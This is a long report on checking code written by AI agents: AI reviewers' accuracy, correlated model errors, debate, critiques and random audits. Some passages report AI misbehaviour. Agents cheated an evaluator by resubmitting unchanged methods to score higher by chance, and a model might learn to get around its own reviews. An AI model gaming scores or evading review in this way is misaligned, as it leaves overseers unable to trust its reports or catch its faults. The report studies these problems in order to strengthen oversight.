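A reviewer can miss real faults or report false ones. Recall is the share of real problems that it reports, and precision is the share of reported problems that are real. A reviewer that reports weaker suspicions usually gains recall and loses precision. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Their rule is to make the comments with the highest expected gain:

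gain = P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Suppose a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A finding that is 80 percent likely to be correct saves 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes on average, while one that is 10 percent likely to be correct loses 8 minutes. Under these assumptions, a finding is worth reporting if it is more than about 21 percent likely to be correct.

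This threshold depends on how much harm the fault would do. If a comment about style would save only 10 minutes when correct, it needs a 75 percent chance of being right to be worth reporting. If a fault in the payment code would take 40 hours to fix, even a 1 percent chance is enough. A company should therefore set different thresholds for different parts of its program, and OpenAI lets developers do this through written instructions. But a reviewer that reports many 1 percent suspicions will be wrong about 99 times for each fault it finds, and people may stop reading its comments long before it finds one.

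The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If findings that the reviewer considers 80 percent likely to be right are right only 20 percent of the time, each one loses a minute on average instead of gaining 41.

OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the automated checks it uses to train its coding models. Those alarms don't take up developers' time, and the checks can use extra information about what the task requires.

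### OpenAI's results

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. It commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. Authors changed their code in response to 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written pull requests.

The lower figure for Codex could mean that more of those comments were wrong, or that people who delegate a whole change to an agent are less willing to revise it. A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was right, because an author may find it easier to accept a harmless suggestion than to argue with it, especially when Codex can make the edit.

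Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the computation the coding agent had used, the reviewer still found a large share of the known serious faults. With less computation, however, its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. A company that reduces the computation used for review may therefore lose the most protection on the code its agents write.

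The faults in this experiment came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed. Suppose a program has 100 serious faults, the earlier reviewer found 60 of them, and the new one finds 54 of those 60. The new reviewer's measured recall is 90 percent, but it may have found only 54 percent of all faults. Finding some of the other 40 wouldn't change its score.

OpenAI is also evaluating its own product, and the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own reviews, but acknowledge they can't measure this directly. They report, without giving figures, that fewer merged changes now need later repairs. They also warn against treating a review that finds nothing as a guarantee.

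### Tests by other organizations

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change merged, and people found the other half afterwards. For each of 1,000 changes to open-source projects, an AI reviewer received the change and a copy of the repository, with no hint that there was a bug. Yang and colleagues did this work at Microsoft, which makes the tool that ran the reviewers.

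The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug within its first five comments on 71.9 percent of the changes, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, did so on 47.7 percent. Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on 800 changes to two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

In runs of the six strongest models, the reviewers opened the faulty file 95.6 percent of the time but identified the bug only 56.2 percent of the time. They mostly read and searched, and only 8 percent of their steps ran any code. The test measures only recall, so making four false comments alongside a true one does not lower a reviewer's score.

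In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked AI reviewers to decide whether finished code was correct. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten coding agents and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. The same ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. They were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

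Seven of the models were lenient and accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct code. Every model's acceptance rate for correct code was at most 15 percentage points above its rate for wrong code. A reviewer that accepts 77 percent of wrong code can therefore accept at most 92 percent of correct code, so its approval multiplies the odds that the code is correct by no more than 1.2.

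These results look much worse than Yang and colleagues', but the task was harder. The wrong code had been submitted as finished, often after passing its writers' own tests, so the more obvious faults had probably been removed. A reviewer can also list five suspected faults, including the real one, and still be unable to decide whether the code should be merged.

How useful AI code reviewers appear to be in everyday use depends on what researchers count. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 open-source projects and classed about 71 percent of 53,086 comments as useful, because a person had marked the discussion as resolved or said they had fixed the problem. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted only 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly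 lower rate than for human suggestions. People can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, so the 71 percent figure probably overstates how often the comments were right. The 16.6 percent figure may understate it, because a programmer can fix a real fault in a different way from the one suggested.

Cynthia and colleagues examined developers' replies to unresolved comments and found that the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the code's author had designed it that way on purpose. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* also found that adopted AI suggestions added more code and complexity than adopted human suggestions, which is a reason to be careful about maintainability.

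### How much a second reviewer adds

If one AI reviewer misses some faults, a company can add another. Suppose each of them misses 20 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share that gets past both is higher. For two reviewers who each miss a share *m*, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, it is

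m² + ρm(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 12 percent of faults, three times as many as with independent misses.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, out of 100 | Faults that the second catches, out of the first's 20 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Each reviewer catches 80 percent of faults in every row, so a company can't learn what the pair is worth by testing them separately.

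In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models share mistakes. They compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

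*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions if their errors are independent. If the actual figure is 91 percent, they show half of the possible extra agreement, (91 − 82) / (100 − 82). The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. By this measure, too, models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

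Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

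These experiments used older models and exam questions instead of code. In a newer study of programming, Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents the same 280 series of 20 requests. In 16 percent of the series, or about 45, all ten agents failed on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one such series would have been expected. Some tasks are hard for every model, so models can fail together even if their developers trained them differently.

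Human and AI reviewers may be less likely to miss the same bugs. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, which implies a correlation of about 0.17 between human and AI misses. Together, the people and the model caught 82.1 percent of the bugs. People were relatively better at finding maintainability problems, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. The true overlap in misses may be larger, since the data can't include bugs that nobody has found.

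### A different model, a fresh context or different information

To test whether using different models makes code reviews more independent, Yang and colleagues had an agent merge three separate reviews into one. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol identified 57 percent of the known bugs in its first five comments. Merging three reviews by Sol raised this to 61 percent, and merging reviews by Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 60 percent. If the reviews had missed bugs independently of one another, either group of three would have found about 92 percent.

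The agent that merged the reviews may have discarded some true findings, so the reviewers may have missed fewer of the same problems than these figures suggest. Either way, paying for three reviews was poor value, because both groups cost more than three times as much as a single review, while telling one copy of Sol to report more findings raised the figure to 63 percent at slightly lower cost.

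The second reviewer's ability can also matter more than its origin. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a solution to each of 116 programming-contest problems and another reviewed it. The reviewer submitted the final version without being able to run the code. The table shows how many final programs passed the hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
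|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5's programs improved more after Claude's review than after its own, but Claude writing alone did slightly better, at about half the cost. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. The problems were short and self-contained, and the models' ranking may reverse with newer versions. A company should still check that its reviewing model is good enough to improve the first model's work.

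GPT-5.5 could do this damage because it rewrote the programs. If a reviewer only reports problems, the program's author can disagree. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told two coding agents that correct work had failed its checks. The work still passed after about 98 percent of the unnecessary repairs.

A cheaper option is to have the same model review the code in a new conversation, where it can't see the one in which it wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely their own patches were to be correct. When the rating took place in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99 percent chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. This fell to 92 percent when the model rated the patch later in the original conversation, and to 89 percent when it rated the patch in the same reply that contained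 it. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not by itself make it more lenient.

The 99 percent is far better than the near-chance results in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, probably because the models in Khullar and colleagues' study wrote each patch in one step and left more obvious faults.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a less consistent benefit from reviewing in a fresh session, using 30 programs, documents and scripts with 150 inserted errors. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7 percent. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, not significantly different from the fresh review. A fresh session takes so little effort that it is probably worth using anyway.

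AI reviewers can differ in general strictness as well as in favouritism. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents each scored research papers written by all three. Codex gave the lowest scores to every agent's papers and Kimi Code gave the highest, so the reviewer's general strictness mattered more than who had written the paper. A company that switches to a stricter reviewer may get more rejections without better judgements, as happened with the strict models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

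Even very limited outside information can help. Cuadron and Gupta told agents when their work had failed hidden tests, but not why, and gave them one chance to repair it. The average share of series that the agents completed rose from 51 to 59 percent. Starting a new conversation without this message did not help. Few companies have a complete set of hidden tests, but a person who tries the feature can often give the agent the same message.

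Code comments and pull request descriptions can also mislead an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues describe a faulty condition in a change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, that every model approved. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition should do, and the models accepted this without checking that the code did it. When a coding agent writes the code, the comments and the description, all three may contain the same mistake.

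Some companies give their AI reviewers more of the project's history. Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, explain that Salesforce's review system uses work items, earlier pull requests and past defects, and looks for patterns in production failures that reviewers should have caught. This could expose faults that no model would notice from the changed lines alone, but they don't measure how many. A company also has to check that the reviewer receives this information. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a review program finishing without an error does not by itself show that the reviewer received the complete material or produced a usable response.

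### Agents that review their own code

Many organizations nevertheless have agents check their own work. In a November 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies conclude that they need a separate reviewer.

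Developers often review code that an agent has also reviewed. In the same survey, 82 percent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. This may help explain why Newman and colleagues did not find that developers with AI review tools had less difficulty keeping up. Public projects seem to rely less on people. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

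Seventy-four percent of LeadDev's respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms, but a person who checks only the tool's comments won't find the faults it missed. Only 22 percent said their organizations track escaped defects, so many of the others may never learn how many faults their AI reviewers miss.

At the booking company, an AI review can add evidence that the code still charges a patient for a cancelled plan. The reviewer can find this fault even if the same model wrote the code, because the billing job will create the extra charge whether or not the model predicts it. The meaning of "monthly" is harder to check. If the only guidance is the manager's two paragraphs, every reviewer may interpret it as 30 days, and five approvals would provide no more evidence than one.

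The manager can make that mistake easier to detect by giving the reviewer the charges that the clinic's bookkeeper expects. It may also help to have the reviewer write down what the feature should do before it sees the agent's code and description, since Huang and colleagues found that models wrote worse tests after seeing faulty code. To decide whether a second reviewer is worth its cost, the company can plant faults and count how many the second reviewer finds among those the first missed. If the first misses 20 of 100 faults and the second finds only 4 of those 20, the company will probably gain more by giving its reviewers better information than by adding a third.

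## Judging work beyond the reviewer's competence

Better information makes an AI reviewer more useful, but someone still has to decide whether to believe its report. Suppose the reviewer tells the manager at the booking company that two payments arriving at the same moment can corrupt a patient's balance, and the coding agent replies that the database prevents this. The manager doesn't know how databases handle simultaneous changes, and spending another day with the code wouldn't help. People who want to delegate difficult work to AI systems often argue that checking work takes less skill than producing it. If so, a manager who couldn't have written the payment code might still be able to judge it.

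### Whether checking is easier than making

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has defended this claim for almost every field of research and development. In his experience, even a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that they couldn't have come up with, and testing a computer chip is much easier than building it. For software, he assumes that the buyer can use the program, get a clear explanation of it and have the producer write good tests. A coding agent will supply the explanation and the tests, but neither is independent of the code it wrote.

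John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, objects that people who delegate work often don't know what to pay attention to. He thinks most things in his house are worse than they could be, in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle, but the pain comes much later and he has to work out the cause. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook. Money doesn't solve the problem. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* points out that even if somebody knew how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer, Jeff Bezos couldn't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know.

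Several commenters replied that Wentworth had confused "easier" with "easy". Trying out a chair is easier than making one, even if the buyer misses something. Wentworth answered that with a dangerous AI system, one essential property that is hard to check is enough to make delegation unsafe.

Work can be easier to check than to produce and still be too hard for the reviewer to check. Checking an AI agent's payment code might take a tenth of the expertise needed to write it, which could still be more than the manager has. The manager can ask for work that is easier to check, such as a simpler design, and refuse anything the agent can't demonstrate. This is safer, but the manager will sometimes reject good work.

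*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Suppose reviewers notice 80 of every 100 errors, and training removes nine-tenths of those 80. The work improves, with 28 errors left instead of 100, but reviewers notice only 8 of them. Their detection rate has fallen from 80 to 29 percent, although they are as skilled as before.

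### From a Sudoku grid to a research conclusion

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses Sudoku as an example of work that is hard to do but trivial to check. Anyone can confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. In mathematics, the clearest example of work of this kind is a machine-checked proof. Without a machine, even experts can miss a subtle flaw. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them refuted it.

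Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but little time to check by using it. This check works for the pages a user can see. The table separates what a non-expert can check from what still takes expertise.

| Work | What a non-expert can check | What still takes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| A completed Sudoku grid | Every row, column and box | Nothing |
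| A claim that the booking software has a security hole | Whether a demonstration opens another patient's record | How to repair the hole |
| A claim that it has no security holes | Whether a list of known attacks fails | Whether the list is missing an attack |
| An architecture, meaning the way a program is divided into parts | How long a trial change takes | Whether future changes will resemble the trial |
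| A research conclusion | Whether the numbers match the data | Whether the experiment answers the question |

One example proves that a system has a security hole, but no number of failed attacks proves that it has none. A non-expert should therefore prefer claims that somebody can demonstrate. But one demonstration can rarely settle whether an architecture or a research conclusion is sound, and even experts may disagree.

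People often correct such judgements over time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. A company can also learn from its mistakes if they are easy to see and do little harm. But it may not discover that a backup is unusable until it loses the original data.

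### Critiques with a checkable flaw

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise work by a more capable system. One such method gives the judge a critic, a model that points out possible flaws in the work. Jan Leike explains in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but find it much easier to judge whether something is a bug once a model has pointed it out.

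One AI system does the work. Another, the critic, looks for flaws and describes each one so that the judge can check it, and the judge carries out the checks. For the dispute about simultaneous payments, the critic could write a script that sends two payments of 50 euros to a test account that owes 100. If the account still owes 50 euros afterwards, the manager has seen the fault without learning anything about databases.

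This assumes that the critic finds the serious flaws, that each has a demonstration the judge can follow, and that the judge can recognize which flaws matter. The people who worked with CriticGPT were mostly experienced programmers, so its results are weaker evidence that critiques help someone who can't program. Cuadron and Gupta's near-chance results on finished code also raise doubts, because a critic that can't recognize faulty work has little to show the judge.

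A non-expert can sometimes verify that the checks work. The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied told them, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had failures recreated, then confirmed that the corresponding tests failed. This doesn't require reading the tests, but someone has to think of which failures to recreate.

### Debate

For difficult decisions, the same operator asked models from several companies to answer one question separately, with reasons and risks. If their answers conflicted, she still had to choose between them. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, has the systems challenge each other until the judge needs to settle only a small point. One version works like this:

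1. The defender states a conclusion and divides the argument for it into a few claims that together imply it.
2. The opponent picks the claim that it considers false.
3. The defender divides that claim into smaller ones, and the opponent picks again.
4. When a claim is small enough, the judge checks it, and the answer decides the debate.

If the defender offers ten claims each time, three rounds narrow the argument to one claim out of 1,000. In the argument about payments, that claim might be that the program locks a patient's record before it reads the balance. The manager could ask a database specialist to check that in ten minutes, which is much cheaper than hiring one to review all 4,000 lines.

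Debate assumes that a false conclusion depends on at least one claim the judge can recognize as false, and that the opponent is able and willing to find it. If both systems overlook the same flaw, they will never debate it. The judge must also be reliable on the final point, since a mistake there decides the debate.

These assumptions are most plausible for a deductive argument, where one false step can invalidate the conclusion. They fit poorly when a conclusion depends on many uncertain findings taken together. If the systems debate whether the instalment code will be easy to maintain, they may argue about how much five copies of the tax calculation matter, which the manager can't judge either. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, say it is unclear whether debate and similar methods will work for research tasks that require this kind of judgement. They argue this point but don't test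 it experimentally.

### Breaking the work into parts

Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones, giving each to someone or something that can judge it, and combining the answers. To decide whether the instalment feature is ready, the manager could use a proof checker to confirm that the charges add up, ask the bookkeeper about the dates, hire a specialist to test access to patient records, and let two clinics try the pages.

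The parts have to cover the whole question, and each has to be easier to judge than the original. Even then, the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. If the manager needs 20 correct answers, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Two parts can also be correct on their own but conflict with each other, for example if the refund is right but the tax record still shows the original bill.

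Combining the answers is difficult when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose the manager starts with even odds that the payment system works and receives ten favourable test reports. A working system is twice as likely as a faulty one to produce each favourable report. If the reports are independent, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten tests used the same imitation of the payment provider, and there is a 10 percent chance that this imitation would hide a fault completely, the chance of a fault is about 9 percent. A manager who treated these reports as independent would be far too confident, even if each report was accurate about what it tested.

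Bowkis and colleagues consider this the main unsolved problem for decomposition and debate. They are concerned with whether a new AI system is safe, and ten studies of that question might share a mistaken theory of how models behave. An AI system could help by listing the assumptions each study depends on, but it may overlook an assumption that it shares.

### Testing help for non-experts

Researchers can test these methods on work that experts can judge and the participants can't. Samuel Bowman and colleagues made an early case for this design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Non-experts judge the work with help from an AI system, and the researchers use experts' answers to see whether the help improved their judgement. A comparison group without help provides the baseline. The result can be expressed as the share of the gap that the help closes:

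gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (experts − unassisted)

If non-experts are right 50 percent of the time alone and 70 percent of the time with critiques, and experts are right 90 percent of the time, the critiques close half the gap between non-experts and experts. The researchers should also score the AI system's own verdicts. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, the non-experts would have done better to copy its verdicts, and the experiment hasn't shown that people can supervise it. Some of the cases should contain convincing but false advice, since a method that helps only when the AI is right offers little protection.

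The booking company could try this with 40 old changes whose security a specialist has already assessed. Half of its managers would judge them with critiques and half without. The results would show whether critiques help these managers with this kind of change. They would be weaker evidence about work that no available expert can judge, because the test needs somebody who knows the right answer.

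### Unpublished research questions

Research often has no answer key, but people who have spent months on a question are well placed to judge an attempt at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a prediction model is given data that differs from what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

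Both papers received clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most technical problems themselves. Their research judgement was much worse. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

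The agents also had AI reviewers, which makes the study a useful test of critiques. An AI review of the second paper objected, much as Nguyen did, that six failed statistics don't establish a general conclusion. But the reviews mixed the most damaging objections with many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. A manager who followed their reviews would have correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, without some good papers, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers can distinguish good work from bad.

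They found no significant attempt by the agents to misrepresent results. The agents had even dropped attractive claims when experiments failed to support them. Checking for honesty wouldn't have been enough, because the agents accurately reported experiments that were too weak to answer the question.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is noisy too. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the scores were so low that bias or noise is unlikely to explain both rejections, and repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test several on more papers.

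### Research with a measurable target

The same Claude model did much better when it could get its attempts scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it at Anthropic to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score from a separate evaluator.

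The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. It also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The agents' best-scoring methods beat the untrained models on a held-out benchmark for all ten problems. Most of the improvements also appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. But when the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so their success depended on people choosing several good measures.

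Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers addressed, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Testing the winner on a held-out benchmark guards against this error.

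Some agents tried to exploit the same noise. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. That rate includes only detected cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The two studies differ in their topics, software and standards of success, so they don't isolate the effect of having a score. Still, the contrast suggests that a company can more safely hand over tasks that have one. For example, an agent asked to halve a page's loading time can try hundreds of ideas, and a non-expert can read the result. There is no comparable score for deciding whether the company needs a new architecture, and Goodhart's law would apply to an invented one, such as the number of files per feature. Chen and colleagues make a similar point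 about their own field, where agents have no score to improve if nobody has measured the harmful behaviour.

### How coding agents affect their users' understanding

All these methods still need experts, whether to choose the measures, settle the last point in a debate or score the non-experts. Programmers have traditionally gained much of their expertise by writing code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), the experiment behind Ferris and Bonilla's warning about lost understanding, tested what happens when an agent writes the code instead.

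Fifty-four computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a variation of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Without access to the full code, the students then answered 12 questions about their own programs, such as how the game would change if a particular line changed. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot's help.

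Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than students with the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on comprehension. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen agent user at least 71 percent of the time. The agent group did only slightly better on the follow-up task. Its students started with better programs, but their weaker understanding seems to have made those programs harder to extend.

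The way students reviewed the agent's edits mattered too, although these groups are small and some students belong to more than one.

| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Let the next prompt accept them automatically | 6 | 61.5% |
| Overrode some of them | 15 | 66.1% |
| Accepted all of them with one click | 20 | 66.4% |
| Accepted them file by file | 7 | 77.7% |

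Students who reviewed the code file by file had also done better on a quiz before the experiment, so careful review may not account for the whole difference. Even they didn't reach the average of the students who wrote their own code. Most students in the agent group knew they understood less but still preferred the agent.

Balepur and colleagues studied students working on one small project with GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Nobody had told the students they would be asked questions about the code, and a professional who expects to maintain a program might read it more carefully. The study measured how well the students understood one program, not whether they became better programmers over several years.

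For companies, the most worrying result may be that weaker students who used the agent submitted code about as accurate as stronger students' code. A manager who chooses reviewers by the quality of the code they submit could put someone in charge of payments who can't explain how payments work. The company could instead ask a prospective reviewer to predict what a small change to the payment code would do, then run the changed code and compare the result with the prediction. It could also have future reviewers write some of that code themselves. This would delay the first version, but the company would have someone who can tell whether the agent or its critic is right about what happens when two payments arrive at once.

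## Audits, staged release and limits on unread work

Even an engineer who understands a company's payment code can't read every change its AI agents make. The company has to decide which changes she should read and how to limit the damage from faults in the rest. Both decisions depend on how much harm a fault could do and how easily the company could undo that harm.

### Sorting changes by harm and reversibility

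The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk. If an agent gets three lines of a help page wrong, someone can correct the page in minutes, but three wrong lines in the code that deletes old invoices could destroy records the company has to keep.

In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (2026), Danjou recommends sorting changes by how much review they need. He would automatically merge a routine update to an outside library if it passes the tests and a security scan. He would spot-check a change that reorganizes code without altering what it does. He would reserve deep review for changes that alter behaviour, touch code shared across the program, or are hard to reverse. Danjou's company sells merging tools, and he reports no test of the rule. But the idea is common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and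 half said they require additional human review for high-risk changes.

Some changes cannot be undone. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) lists sent emails, money that has moved, apps already on people's phones and deleted database columns. A company has to prepare corrections for these in advance, for example by writing and testing the refund code before it charges anyone. The table shows how the booking company might sort some of its changes.

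| Change | Harm if it is wrong | Can the company undo it? | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page | A few confused patients | Yes, in minutes | Automated checks alone |
| Reorganized code for appointment reminders | Some patients miss an appointment | Mostly | Automated checks, with a random audit |
| Instalment charges | Patients pay twice | Only by refunding them later | Full review |
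| Deletion of old invoice data | Lost financial records | Only with a usable backup | Full review and a trial restore of the backup |
| New rules for who can see patient records | Strangers read medical details | No | Full review by a security specialist |

In a random audit, somebody thoroughly reads a random sample of the changes in a group. A few audits should also cover changes that get only automated checks, or nobody will notice when a dangerous change ends up among them.

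That can easily happen, because a sorting rule rates a change before anyone has understood it, so it relies on proxies too. One common proxy is whether a change affects code or only configuration, the settings and data files a program reads as it runs. paddo describes a nearly six-hour outage in November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Someone changed the permissions on a database, which made a query return duplicate rows. The resulting file was too big for the program that read it, which crashed. A rule that sent only code changes to full review would have let the permissions change skip that review.

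An agent's description of its own change is another weak proxy. If the rule relies on the agent's claim that it only reorganized some code, a change in behaviour may get no more than a spot check. People can also game the rule. If changes of up to 50 lines skip review, a developer in a hurry can have an agent split a 400-line change into eight smaller ones.

Meta's system for approving low-risk changes uses several filters so that approval doesn't depend on a single proxy. Adams and colleagues write that the system first classifies each change by its author and source and excludes ineligible ones. The rest go through simple rules, a risk score from a machine-learning model, an AI review and a final set of deterministic checks. When Meta raised the score's cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk, the approval rate reached 60.31 percent. Adams and colleagues conclude that the system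 did not compromise production safety during its gradual expansion.

A company that loosens such a cutoff should measure the fault rate separately for the changes it newly approves. Suppose that out of 10,000 changes, the 2,500 with the lowest scores contain 5 serious faults and the next 2,500 contain 20. If the company automatically approves the lowest-scoring half instead of the lowest-scoring quarter, the fault rate among automatically approved changes rises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, which may still look acceptable. But the rate among the added changes is 0.8 percent, four times the original rate.

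### What a random audit can find

To know those fault rates, the company has to audit some of the changes. If a share *f* of changes hide a serious fault, and auditors recognize a share *d* of the faults they inspect, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one fault is

P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

The table applies this to a large group of changes in which 1 percent hide a serious fault.

| Changes audited | Chance of finding a fault if auditors catch all they inspect | Chance if they catch 70% |
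|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 299 | 95% | 88% |
| 427 | 99% | 95% |

At half an hour each, 427 audits take about 214 hours. A smaller audit that finds nothing provides only weak reassurance. Even if 50 audits find no serious fault, about 9 percent of changes could still have one, according to the 3/n rule for clean track records, adjusted for the faults that auditors miss.

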